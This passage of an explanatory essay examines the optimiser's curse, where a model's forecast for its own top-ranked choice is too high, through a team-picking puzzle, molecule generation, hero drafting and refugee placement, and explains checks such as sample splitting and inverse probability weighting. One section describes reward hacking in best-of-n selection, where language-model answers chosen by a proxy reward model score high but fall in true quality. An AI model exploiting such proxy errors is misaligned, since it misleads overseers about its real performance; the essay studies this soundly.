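Reaching that point by counting results alone would take far too many games. The largest of 11,628 independent chance errors is typically about 3.9 standard errors. Keeping it to 5 points would require about 1,500 games for each team against this opponent. If line-ups kept arriving at random, that would take about 100 billion games in total, even if it made no difference which side a team was on, and the puzzle's full database held only about a million.

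Knowing the right kind of model can greatly reduce this problem. The puzzle's rules depend on little more than each character's element and level, and abstractapplic worked out from the 65,535 games that the characters formed something like rock-paper-scissors. In a game this simple, a modeller can realistically make every prediction accurate by finding the rules. This is much harder in a real sport, where nobody can confirm that the chosen kind of model is able to describe how matches are really decided.

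More data of the same kind helps with only some causes of error:

| Cause of error | More records of the same kind | Randomly assigned picks | A second model fitted to separate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance results | Reduce the error | No help | Removes the bias from the forecast |
| Misspecification | No help | No help | No help if it has the same form |
| Regularisation | Help if rare picks keep their share and the penalty weakens | No help if some picks stay rare | No help if it has the same penalty |
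| Confounded picks | No help | Remove the error | No help |

Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest with what they call "medium data". When there are very few records, the model is visibly unreliable and nobody trusts it, and when there are very many, an analyst can check its recommendation against real outcomes. In between, a model can look accurate and stable even though the records contain almost nothing about the option it recommends. The puzzle fits this description because it has 65,535 games but only two against the opponent that mattered.

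## How large has the shortfall been where it was measured?

Peterson's recommended team won 62.05% of its games, a shortfall of about 13 percentage points. The best possible team would have won 81.47%, so his regret was about 19 points. Both figures are reliable because the puzzle's author wrote the rules and could replay the match as many times as he wanted. The test code released with the answers plays 100,000 games per team, so the standard error is about 0.15 points.

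### The rules behind the records

Apart from Nullifying Nightmare, every character has one of three elements and a level from 1 to 6:

| Level | Fire | Water | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volcano Villain | Arch-Alligator | Landslide Lord |
| 2 | Oil Ooze | Captain Canoe | Earth Elemental |
| 3 | Fire Fox | Maelstrom Mage | Dire Druid |
| 4 | Inferno Imp | Siren Sorceress | Quartz Questant |
| 5 | Phoenix Paladin | Warrior of Winter | Rock-n-Roll Ranger |
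| 6 | Blaze Boy | Tidehollow Tyrant | Greenery Giant |

Water beats Fire, Fire beats Earth and Earth beats Water, regardless of level. When two characters share an element, the higher level wins, except that level 1 beats level 6. Equal levels have an even chance. The winner of each fight stays on, and a side loses the match when it has nobody left.

The best team against the known opponent is Arch-Alligator, Blaze Boy, Greenery Giant, Phoenix Paladin and Rock-n-Roll Ranger. Of the opposing five, only Tidehollow Tyrant can beat Blaze Boy. Greenery Giant is sure to lose only to the opposing Phoenix Paladin, and has an even fight with the opposing Greenery Giant. Arch-Alligator beats the Tyrant and the Paladin and loses to the other three.

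Arch-Alligator beats only two of the five opponents, but those two stop its strongest teammates. This explains why Peterson found it in so many of the highest-rated teams even though its individual match-ups looked poor.

### What each method achieved

The players described their methods in comments, so we can compare their methods with their results. One of them, gjm, used a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the records. Peterson's model rated its tenth-best team at 71.2%, so it rated every team outside its top ten no higher than that.

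| Team chosen by | Method | True win rate | Rating by Peterson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | The published rules | 81.47% | 71.2% or less |
| gjm | Random forest, rating every team | 80.40% | 71.2% or less |
| simon | Peterson's code, on original and side-swapped records together | 76.53% | 71.2% or less |
| GuySrinivasan | A hand-made score for every team | 72.41% | 71.2% or less |
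| Jemist | Adding up win rates for pairs of characters | 70.01% | 71.2% or less |
| abstractapplic | Finding patterns and reasoning from them | 66.97% | 71.2% or less |
| Peterson | Boosted trees, rating every team | 62.05% | 75.5% |
| Yonge | Counting wins against each opposing character | 36.00% | 71.2% or less |
| Random | Five random characters | 28.55% | |

The table leaves out two players who picked the same team as someone listed, and lsusr, whose team won 14.97%.

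Peterson's search gained 63% of the possible improvement over a random team. Jemist did better with simple addition, and gjm did much better with the same kind of search as Peterson.

gjm's team was Peterson's team with one change, Blaze Boy in place of Nullifying Nightmare. That change was worth 18 points. Peterson's model rated gjm's team at least 4 points lower than his own, so it misjudged the difference between two teams with four characters in common by more than 22 points.

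Held-out calibration also suggested changing this team's forecast in the wrong direction. Peterson's suggested correction to 78% would have increased the shortfall to 16 points. Raising the forecasts would have been right for some other strong teams. The model underrated the best team by at least 10 points, gjm's by at least 9, simon's by at least 5 and GuySrinivasan's by at least 1. These four are not a fair sample of strong teams, since they all include Blaze Boy and a single error may explain all four underestimates. Still, an upward correction can be right for strong teams in general but wrong for the team a search selects for its high rating.

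The identity from Berman and colleagues splits the shortfall into two parts, the top prediction minus the best true value, and the regret:

13.45 = (75.5 − 81.47) + 19.42.

The bracket is negative, so even the highest of the 11,628 predictions was lower than the best team's true win rate. With unbiased predictions, the bracket would be at least zero on average. One negative value proves little, but it is consistent with the validation games, where the model's predictions also seemed too close to the middle.

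### Was it noise or bias?

A single game gives only the sum of the bias and the chance error in a team's forecast. Chance error alone could produce a gap this large, since the earlier calculation with 19 equally good characters gave 13.2 points without any bias. A consistent tendency to overrate Nullifying Nightmare against this opponent could also produce it.

Some of the evidence points to noise. For example, Peterson's top team changed after longer training or swapping the sides. Under *D&D.Sci 4th Edition*, simon also reported that after merging the original and swapped records and training for 1,500 steps, the code chose the team that won 76.53%. Merging doubled the number of games in which the known opponents appeared in the Blue columns, so the improvement is consistent with the model having been short of relevant games, though it could also have been luck.

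The most relevant games gave the model little evidence for comparing Blaze Boy with the Nightmare. Only 352 games had at least four of the five opponents on one side. If those opponents were on Blue in half of these games, and Blaze Boy and the Nightmare were of average popularity, each would appear on Green in about 46. The difference between their win rates would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The model also learned from other games, but those are less relevant to this match.

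The Nightmare looks more like bias. It was in four of the model's top ten teams and in half of the ten players' entries, although the players used very different methods. Bad luck in the records they all shared probably doesn't explain this, because an average character appears on each side in about 17,000 games, enough to measure its general win rate to within about 0.4 points. The Nightmare was strong in general but not against this opponent, so more records of the same kind would not have corrected a method that looked only at general strength.

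The code that generated the puzzle is public, so an analyst could separate the two causes by generating many new sets of 65,535 games, fitting the same model to each, and recording its prediction for Peterson's team. The average error would be the bias, and the spread of the predictions would be the noise.

### A forecast that was too low

The random forest instead underestimated the chosen team's win rate. After seeing the results, gjm said that the predicted rate had been "substantially less than the real ~80%", and suspected that the good result was largely luck.

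The shortfall can be negative when a predictor pulls its forecasts towards the average by more than the search inflates them. Suppose teams win 30% on average against some opponent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the errors in the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the top team's raw estimate is 75%, its expected true rate is about 68%, so a model that reports the raw estimate will overstate it by 7 points. A model that reports only 60% of each team's lead over the average will choose the same team but give it 57%, which is 11 points too low.

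Averaging probably had this effect on gjm's forest. When few past games resemble a line-up, the trees rely on games between less similar teams, whose results are closer to ordinary. The low forecast isn't evidence against the choice, which was only about 1 point worse than the best possible. It also doesn't show that random forests rank teams better than boosted trees, since one match produced one winner from each method.

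### Right about the wrong opponents

Yonge's team had a larger gap between evidence and outcome than Peterson's. Teams with at least four of its five characters had won 77% of their recorded games, and the exact team had won both of its games. It won only 36% of its games against the known opponent. Three of its characters belonged to Earth, so Phoenix Paladin could beat all three.

The 77% was an average over whatever opponents had turned up, not a forecast for this match, and Yonge took it as a sign of general strength. A similar gap appears in a side contest where players' own teams faced one another. According to output quoted under *An analysis of the Less Wrong D&D.Sci 4th Edition game*, Peterson's model gave one line-up an 80.5% chance against the average of all possible teams, its highest rating of that kind. Jemist entered the same line-up in the contest, and it won an average of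 57% against the nine other entries. The model may have been right about average opponents, but the other entrants had studied the data and did not send average teams.

### Other puzzles in the series

The sequel, *D&D.Sci 5E* (2023), had new rules and only 455 possible teams of three. gjm's boosted trees gave several teams at least an 80% chance of beating the known opponent, but those teams differed between runs, and gjm warned against trusting the numbers. The team gjm submitted did better than a late entry from simon, which had a win rate of 64.44%.

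simon had noticed that teams with a particular pair of characters and one of four partners had never lost to this opponent in about eight recorded games. If each game had a 64.44% chance, eight wins in a row would happen about 3% of the time. That is unlikely for a pattern named in advance, but easy to find when somebody looks through hundreds of teams for an unbeaten record. simon knew this and described the choice as a risk.

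abstractapplic used a model differently, choosing a team by reasoning and then asking XGBoost to rate every alternative. The model put the chosen team at or near the top, which abstractapplic found reassuring. After the answers came out, abstractapplic admitted to having failed "to stick the landing" in this part of the puzzle and named better preparation of the model's inputs as the main thing missing.

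In another puzzle, *D&D.Sci Dungeoncrawling*, players used about 3,000 records to plan three expeditions, all of which had to succeed. One entrant submitted the plan that a boosted-tree model with an added calibration step rated best. A neural network and tests on held-out data had both suggested that the plan would do badly. The best of the five entries succeeded 48.29% of the time and a perfect plan always succeeded, so this entrant's regret was at least 51 points.

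### Molecules scored by a second model

Drug designers face a similar problem with many more candidates. They fit a predictor to molecules that laboratories have tested, then use a search program to generate new molecules with high predicted activity. Making and testing each one is expensive, so researchers often use a second predictor as a check.

Renz and colleagues did this in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). They took three datasets of 667 to 842 tested molecules, each for a different biological target, and divided each into random halves. They then fitted three random forests:

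- The optimisation model, fitted to the first half, guided the search.
- The model control, fitted to the same half with different random numbers, showed how far the search relied on quirks of one particular fit.
- The data control, fitted to the second half, showed how far it relied on quirks of one half of the data.

Each model scored a molecule by the share of its trees that predicted activity. Three search programs maximised the optimisation score, which kept rising while the control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting features that raised one model's score without making a molecule more active.

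Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, disputed that explanation. They held out a tenth of the molecules from all three models, added close chemical relatives to make the comparison smoother, and scored the combined set. The models' scores already differed on these molecules. Among those with the highest optimisation scores, the average difference between the optimisation and data-control scores was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target, even the top molecules, with optimisation scores of 0.5 to 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2.

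They then used the control scores of held-out molecules with similar optimisation scores to predict the control scores of the invented molecules. The actual control scores did not fall below the predicted range, so the gap could have arisen without the search programs exploiting any special weakness.

This is stronger evidence that the search programs weren't at fault than that the method is sound. The molecules that one model rated highest were rated lower by a second model, even though no new molecules had been generated. That is the simplest form of the optimiser's curse. There was also very little data. One dataset had 40 active molecules, so setting aside a tenth left about 18 in each half. With so few examples, two random forests can easily have similar overall accuracy but disagree about which molecules are best.

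Langevin and colleagues next built two tasks on which the models agreed about held-out molecules. For one, they divided closely matched pairs of molecules between the halves. For the other, they made the forests less sensitive to individual molecules by using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three molecules in each final group instead of one. Searches on these tasks produced no major gap between the scores. They had also switched the starting molecules from a random selection in a large public database to held-out molecules, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. They acknowledged that search programs might still exploit errors in other cases.

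Neither experiment strictly measured a shortfall, because nobody tested the invented molecules. A control model can share the optimisation model's mistakes, which hides part of the gap. It can also give a good molecule a low score because the most similar active molecules were in the other half, which exaggerates the gap. Even when the scores agreed, some invented molecules had chemically implausible structures, such as long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds.

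In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023), Gendreau, Turk and colleagues simulated the missing laboratory tests with a neural network that supplied a true value for any molecule. Predictors fitted to a small sample had excellent estimated accuracy, but many of the molecules chosen for their predictions missed the targets according to the simulated tests.

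### Measuring noise and bias separately

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, made the separation that a single puzzle result does not allow. They treated an existing predictor of drug potency as the truth, generated datasets of 64 to 8,192 molecules from it, and fitted a small neural network to each. They also fitted the same kind of network to 100,000 molecules, to approximate what it would learn from unlimited data. For the molecules produced by the search, the average gap then splits into two parts:

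predicted − true = (predicted − unlimited-data prediction) + (unlimited-data prediction − true).

The first bracket comes from having too few records, and the second from misspecification. With 128 molecules, the misspecification part was about twice as large as the limited-data part, which then shrank with larger samples, as their theory predicted.

Larger samples made the forecast more accurate but hardly changed the true quality of the molecules the search chose. That quality stayed around 6.8 on a logarithmic scale of potency, where one unit is a tenfold difference, compared with 5.8 for molecules produced at random. Kajino and colleagues suggest that the search kept finding the same reasonably good kind of molecule.

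The proportions will differ elsewhere. Misspecification could matter even more in a laboratory, because predicting real chemistry is harder for a small network than imitating another predictor. But the experiment shows that misspecification can cause most of the shortfall even when records are scarce and noise seems the likely cause.

### Picking the best of many answers

The most systematic measurements come from research on language models. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question, and a second model, called a reward model, predicts how much people would like each one. The program keeps the answer with the highest prediction. Here the answers are the candidates and the reward model is the predictor. Raising n strengthens the search and changes nothing else.

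In 2022 Gao and colleagues set up the experiment that later work has followed. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a "proxy" reward model on its preferences. They then selected answers with the proxy and scored them with the gold model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score at first rose as the search grew stronger, then stalled or fell.

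*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) defines the gap as the proxy score minus the gold score, after putting both on a common scale, and shows how to calculate it for many values of n from one set of answers. Sort N answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If a program draws n of them at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it keeps the answer in position i with probability

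C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula counts the draws in which the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 lower positions. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives the expected prediction and the expected true value.

As an invented example, take four answers with predicted values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and true values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 in the same order:

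| Answers drawn | Expected prediction | Expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The predictions are right on average, and a little selection helps. Stronger selection almost always picks the one answer whose prediction is far too high, so the true value falls while the predicted value keeps rising. In a larger constructed example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n increases, because the proxy gives high scores to some rare, bad answers.

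*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A small n yields mostly typical answers, which the reward model can score accurately. A large n also brings in unusual answers, for which the reward model had few training examples and relies on misleading patterns. A rise followed by a fall isn't inevitable, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

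Aouad and colleagues asked how much the search can gain from a given amount of training data. In their theory, the true values of the answers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If M comparisons between pairs of answers are available for a single question, the expected true gain over a random answer is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}).

K measures how far selection moves the choice away from the language model's usual answers. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the most the data can do is identify the best of those 2M.

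With 300 comparisons, this limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.2. Once n passes about 1,600, the 300 comparisons limit the gain, and a larger search can raise the prediction but not this limit on the true value. The limit doesn't apply directly to teams, because teams share characters and a record of one team is also evidence about others.

The experiment used 1,000 questions with 600 answers each, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted relationship between performance and the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This is strong evidence about how slowly extra data improves the result of a search. But the experiment doesn't measure any errors about what people want that the gold model, which is also a model, shares with the proxies.

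### Hero-drafting systems scored by predictions

Published systems that recommend characters for real games would be the closest comparison with the puzzle, but their results often don't measure a shortfall. Chen, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *The Art of Drafting*, used 3,056,596 *Dota 2* matches to train a predictor of each team's chance of winning. Their system treats the draft as a game in which two sides take turns picking from 111 characters. Before each pick, it simulates many ways the rest of the draft could go, uses the predictor to rate each finished pair of teams, and favours the picks that lead to high ratings.

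Chen and colleagues report that teams drafted by their search had a significantly higher win rate than teams drafted by other methods. Their experiments were simulations, so that win rate was predicted, not measured in played matches. If the same predictor guided the search and scored the teams, the comparison shows that the search is good at finding teams with high predicted win rates, and the shortfall is zero by construction. Scoring the teams with a separate predictor trained on the same matches would be better, but that predictor could share the first one's errors, as in the molecule experiments.

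*DraftRec* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) avoided this circularity by testing how well its system recommended characters and predicted match outcomes. But neither test shows whether teams would win more often if they followed the recommendations. The closest to a real measurement is Segan, Pysher and Lipson's study of *Heroes of the Storm*, described earlier, in which the players' later results did not support the predicted advantage.

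### What makes the gap large, small or negative

These gaps are on different scales (thirteen points of win rate, 0.3 of a forest's votes, a difference between two reward scores), so averaging them into a typical shortfall makes little sense. The conditions behind them are easier to compare.

Large gaps appeared where there was little data on the best-looking candidates. The puzzle had only two games against the opponent that mattered, and one of the molecule datasets had only 40 active molecules. The total number of records is a poor guide to how much data there is on those candidates. Peterson had about 80 times as many records as the molecule researchers, but nearly all of them were about other matches.

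Where the gap was small, the models already agreed about high-scoring candidates before the search began. Langevin and colleagues got this agreement partly by making their forests less flexible, which suggests that noise had caused much of the disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models have the same form, because they can share errors. Kajino and colleagues found a substantial misspecification error that a second network of the same kind would repeat.

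A stronger search usually widens the gap. It can also lead to a worse choice if the worst errors are on rare candidates, as in the best-of-n examples. Overall calibration doesn't reveal this, so *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how true value changes with a candidate's rank in the pool being searched.

The gap can be negative only if a model pulls its predictions towards the middle, which is separate from how well it ranks teams. Peterson's model and gjm's forest both seem to have done this. In gjm's case it outweighed the effect of selection, but Peterson's model overrated its top team so much that the forecast was still 13 points too high.

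## How can a recommendation be checked without trusting the model that made it?

The easiest check is sample splitting, in which a second model, fitted to separate records, rates the first model's choice. Past matches in which somebody played the recommended team are better evidence, and new matches are better still, but both can be hard to get.

### A second model's rating

The second model's forecast is free of the luck that influenced the choice, but it keeps any error that both models make.

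Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, combining a part that both models share, with a standard deviation of 3, and a part unique to each model, with a standard deviation of 4 (3² + 4² = 5²). If there are 11,628 equally good teams and errors are independent between teams, the first model overrates the team it picks by 19.4 points on average. The shared part accounts for 9/25 of the variance, and so for an average of 7 of those points. The second model's forecast for that team will therefore be about 12 points lower on average, but still 7 points too high. An analyst who sees the 12-point drop could easily believe that the second model has removed all of the error.

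Splitting the records also makes both models noisier. Bastani and colleagues note that decisions tailored to individuals can need four separate samples: two for fitting the models, one for choosing the decisions and one for evaluating them. A team search needs only two, because it rates invented line-ups against a fixed opponent. Many analysts avoid splitting by bootstrapping, which is refitting the model to random resamples of the same records. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct records, so the refitted models share much of the original's random error as well as its systematic errors.

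Disagreement between models is a useful warning. In the comments on *D&D.Sci 4th Edition*, gjm first posted the teams that the random forest rated worst, because of a sign error. A player with a much more basic analysis noticed that the main team looked weak. After fixing the error, gjm saw that Peterson had done something similar but more carefully and got very different results. That prompted gjm to check for overfitting and change the team again, to the one that won 80.40% of its games.

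Peterson's model could even have been checked against itself. The rules treat Green and Blue alike, so a team's chance against the known opponent should be the same on either side. When simon swapped the sides in every record, the code recommended a team that shared only two characters with the original recommendation. Peterson replied that the swap exchanges the first 19 columns with the last 19 and reverses the results. If so, the swapped run is equivalent to rating the same match in the original model with the colours reversed. Anyone can do this in seconds by rating every team from both sides. A large difference between a team's two ratings reveals noise, but the check misses errors that the model makes on both sides, such as overrating Nullifying Nightmare.

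Published papers rarely check a recommendation with even a second model fitted to separate data. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimise a decision and report an improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. In 53 of the 55, the reported improvement was a model's forecast, and in 35 it came from the same model that had been optimised. Only four papers fitted an evaluation model to separate data.

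All 53 studies used the same family of models to optimise and to evaluate, so their evaluations could repeat the optimised model's systematic errors. Nine gave a confidence interval, but none of those intervals allowed for the optimisation. The survey covers only one journal. It counts how researchers measured their improvements, so it can't show how many were false.

### Past matches where somebody made the recommended choice

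Results of real matches can replace the forecast if some past teams happened to do what the model now recommends. The analyst can't always take a plain average of those results, because the recommended choice may have been common in some situations and rare in others. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) corrects for this. For match i, let A<sub>i</sub> be the choice that the team made, g<sub>i</sub> the choice that the model recommends, Y<sub>i</sub> the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and π<sub>i</sub> the probability that the team would make the choice it made. The estimated win rate under the recommendation is

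V = Σ(Y<sub>i</sub> ÷ π<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ π<sub>i</sub>),

where both sums include only the matches with A<sub>i</sub> = g<sub>i</sub>. If the recommended choice had a one-in-ten chance, a match where it was made counts ten times, which makes up for the nine similar matches where the team chose something else.

As an invented example, take 1,000 matches on each of two maps. On the first, teams made the recommended choice half of the time and won 300 of those 500 matches. On the second, they made it a tenth of the time and won 40 of 100. The plain average is 340 ÷ 600, or 57%, which gives the first map too much influence. The weighted estimate is

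(300 ÷ 0.5 + 40 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (500 ÷ 0.5 + 100 ÷ 0.1) = 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50%.

The method needs no model of who wins, but it does have conditions:

- Among matches that look alike in the records, the choice must be unrelated to how well the team would have done with it.
- Every recommended choice must have had some chance of being made.
- The choice in one match must not affect the result of another.
- The analyst must know the probabilities or estimate them well.
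- The matches must have played no part in choosing the recommendation.

Real drafts often break the first condition, because good players prefer certain characters. Weighting can adjust for skill only if the records include it.

Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate can be very imprecise. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, estimate its variance as

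(1 ÷ N²) × Σ(1 − π<sub>i</sub>) × ((Y<sub>i</sub> − V) ÷ π<sub>i</sub>)²,

where N is the number of all matches and the sum again includes only those where the recommended choice was made. Dividing by π<sub>i</sub> before squaring makes rare choices very expensive. In the two-map example, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and 90% of the variance comes from the 100 matches on the second map.

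Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) starts from a model's forecast and uses the matches to correct it. Let m<sub>i</sub> be the model's forecast for the recommended choice in match i. The estimate is the average, over all N matches, of

m<sub>i</sub> + (Y<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>) ÷ π<sub>i</sub>,

with the second term included only where the recommended choice was made. If a model predicts 70% on both maps, the teams won 50 fewer matches than it predicted on the first map and 30 fewer on the second. The correction is −(50 ÷ 0.5 + 30 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 2,000 = −20 points, which brings the estimate back to 50%.

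With the right probabilities, the AIPW estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. If the probabilities are wrong but the model is right, the estimate still becomes accurate as records accumulate, so AIPW is called doubly robust. A good model can also reduce the variance, but only slightly when results are win-or-lose. In the example, a perfect model would lower the standard error only from 2.50 to 2.45 points, because most of the variance comes from luck in individual matches. The model that predicts 70% everywhere raises the standard error to 2.84.

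### Why weighting fails in the puzzle

A typical team appears about 11 times in the puzzle's records, so if the question were how well a team does against ordinary opponents, its win rate would have a standard error of about 15 points. The employers care about one opponent. Counting both colours, the expected number of records of a particular team facing particular opponents is

2 × 65,535 ÷ 11,628² ≈ 0.001.

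About one such pairing in 1,000 has a record, and even the full database of around a million games would contain only about one in 70. An analyst would need about 5 billion games with random line-ups to collect 75 between the recommended team and this opponent.

AIPW is dangerous here because it gives an estimate even when no record contains the pairing, and that estimate is the same 75.5% the analyst wanted to check. The formula is still unbiased because the correction is very large in the rare case where a matching game exists. If Peterson's team had played and won one of the two recorded games against this opponent, and all teams were equally likely to play, AIPW would estimate its win rate at about 142,500%.

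The analyst could loosen the definition of a match to at least four shared characters on each side. Of the 11,628 possible teams, 71 have at least four of the recommended characters, and in 352 games one side had at least four of the given opponent's characters. About 352 × 71 ÷ 11,628, or 2, games would match on both sides. Those games would also be poor evidence, because replacing one character in Peterson's team made a difference of 18 points.

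It is easier to check the broader question of whether teams do better with Arch-Alligator than without it. Arch-Alligator should appear against those near-opponents in about 93 of the 352 games, which is enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of about 6 points. The result could support or undermine one reason for the recommendation, but it would not give the recommended team's chance of winning.

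### The dispute over refugee placement

Weighting works better when there are fewer options. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign each arriving refugee to one of a few dozen places. In 2018, Bansak and several co-authors proposed using a model to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each place. A program would then choose the assignment with the most predicted jobs, without exceeding any place's capacity. According to Bastani and colleagues, this study and another from 2021 used models to estimate that such assignments would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

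Bastani and colleagues tested the approach on an invented population that it could not help. Each refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half an effect of the place. When every place is full, the expected number of jobs is

½ × (the sum of all personal effects) + ½ × (the sum of the place effects over all available positions),

and this is the same whoever goes where. They fitted models to 33,000 invented refugees, then assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 places, and repeated the assignment for 250 groups.

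Boosted trees, the kind of model used in 2018, predicted a false gain of around 60%, which would be about 20 percentage points at an employment rate of 34%. A regularised linear model and a set of random forests had smaller biases, though Bastani and colleagues warn that this ranking changed in other versions of the simulation.

Refitting the models to bootstrapped records, as the 2021 study did, did not solve the problem. The false gain grew for the linear model and shrank for the boosted trees, where it was still large. It mostly disappeared for the forests, but large errors remained in other versions. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) was unbiased but varied too much to be useful, because it uses outcomes only from refugees who were already in the place that the model recommended. If the 43 places had been equally large, that would have been only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees.

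The simulation shows that measuring gains this way can produce a large apparent benefit where none exists. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that the real assignments were useless.

Bansak and colleagues replied in May 2026 with records from one of the largest US resettlement agencies. For refugees who were free to go anywhere, the agency's choice of place had been unrelated to their expected success, so the researchers could treat it as nearly random. They evaluated the 2018 study's original assignments with its original predictions. The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and these were the estimated gains:

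| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecast | 13.2 | Not given |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| AIPW | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| AIPW, using the observed share of matches in each place | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Nine further analyses changed the data, the model, the assignment method or the way probabilities were calculated. Some also pooled small places into one, which makes matches more common. Across all ten analyses, the IPW estimate of the gain ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. It was higher than the model's forecast in six analyses and lower in four. The ten analyses are not independent, because they reuse two groups of refugees, and both groups include people placed in the first nine months of 2016.

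Bansak and colleagues attribute the lack of obvious exaggeration to regularisation. Boosted trees take small steps, have limited size and often use random parts of the data, all of which can pull predictions towards the average. A model may therefore detect the differences between places well enough to make good assignments but understate their size. The same pull towards the average probably made gjm's forest underestimate the chosen team. The newer analyses used Bayesian trees, whose forecasts are posterior means, so choosing the best-looking assignment should not bias them if the prior is reasonable.

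Regularisation can also create a false gain, as in Bastani and colleagues' example, where the penalty divided an effect wrongly. Suppose one refugee has a 60% chance of finding work in any location and another has a 20% chance. A model for a large city has plenty of data and predicts both chances correctly. A separate model for a small town has little data, so regularisation pulls its predictions towards the average, to 50% and 30%. Sending the stronger candidate to the city and the weaker one to the town then appears to produce 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 jobs, and the opposite assignment appears to produce 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, although both actually produce 0.8.

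The direction of the bias therefore depends on which differences the model understates. If it understates real differences between places, its forecast of the gain will be too low. If it understates differences between people more in some places than in others, it can create false differences between places. An analyst can't tell which effect is stronger just from knowing that the model is regularised.

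In the main IPW analysis of the real data, the 2018 assignments could have had anything from no benefit to more than twice the predicted benefit. The model's forecast could therefore be up to 13.6 points too high or 15.6 points too low. Bansak and colleagues conclude that exaggeration did not drive the original result, but this estimate cannot rule it out. Narrowing the uncertainty to 5 points either way would take more than eight times as much data of the same kind.

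The most precise analysis, which used Bayesian trees and estimated probabilities, gives stronger support for a real gain. The model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, and AIPW estimated 8.6, with an interval from 3.1 to 14.0. If the estimated probabilities are right, the model probably exaggerated by no more than about 5 points. With the agency's overall placement frequencies instead, AIPW estimated nearly the same gain, but the interval widened to between 0.0 and 17.0.

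Bastani and colleagues mention the reply in a footnote to a later version of their paper. They say that they shared their criticism privately before publishing, and that Bansak and colleagues responded by developing model-free estimates "to rigorously establish performance gains". In the paper's discussion, they still describe such estimates as too noisy to confirm the gains in refugee matching. The two descriptions can't both be fully right. Judging by the published intervals, the gain seems likely to be positive, but its size is very uncertain.

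Despite their dispute, both teams treat weighting as the more trustworthy check. A method that forecasts a large gain when the true gain is zero may correctly forecast a large gain elsewhere, so you can't tell from the forecast alone whether the gain is real.

### Playing the recommended team

New matches avoid the shortage of past ones. In the puzzle, the employers could ask practice partners to field the opponent's five characters and play the recommended team against them. To test a forecast win rate of p<sub>0</sub> when the true rate may be p<sub>1</sub>, the number of games needed is about

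n = ((1.645 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) ÷ (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of rejecting a correct forecast to 5%, counting only results that are too low. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lower rate if it is true. For a forecast of 75%:

| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 480 |
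| 65% | About 125 |
| 62% | About 75 |
| 55% | About 32 |

Peterson's team almost exactly matches the third row. In 75 games, it would be expected to win about 56 if the forecast were right and 46 or 47 if its true win rate were 62%. The employers should doubt the forecast if the team won about 50 or fewer. At half an hour per game, the test would take nearly 38 hours, which is too long when the match is tomorrow but reasonable before a season.

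This would test the forecast but would not show whether a better team exists. To establish that gjm's team was better than Peterson's, with the same error rates, the employers would need about 75 games with each. Peterson's first and third teams had forecasts of 75.5% and 74.8%. If those were their true win rates, finding out which team was better would take about 47,000 games with each, but choosing the wrong one would lower the win rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

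Practice games test the players as well as the line-up, which matters if the model has recommended characters they rarely use. But the results can mislead, because players improve with practice and stand-in opponents may be weaker than the real ones. If the employers compare two teams, they should choose at random which team plays each game, so that tiredness and learning don't favour either.

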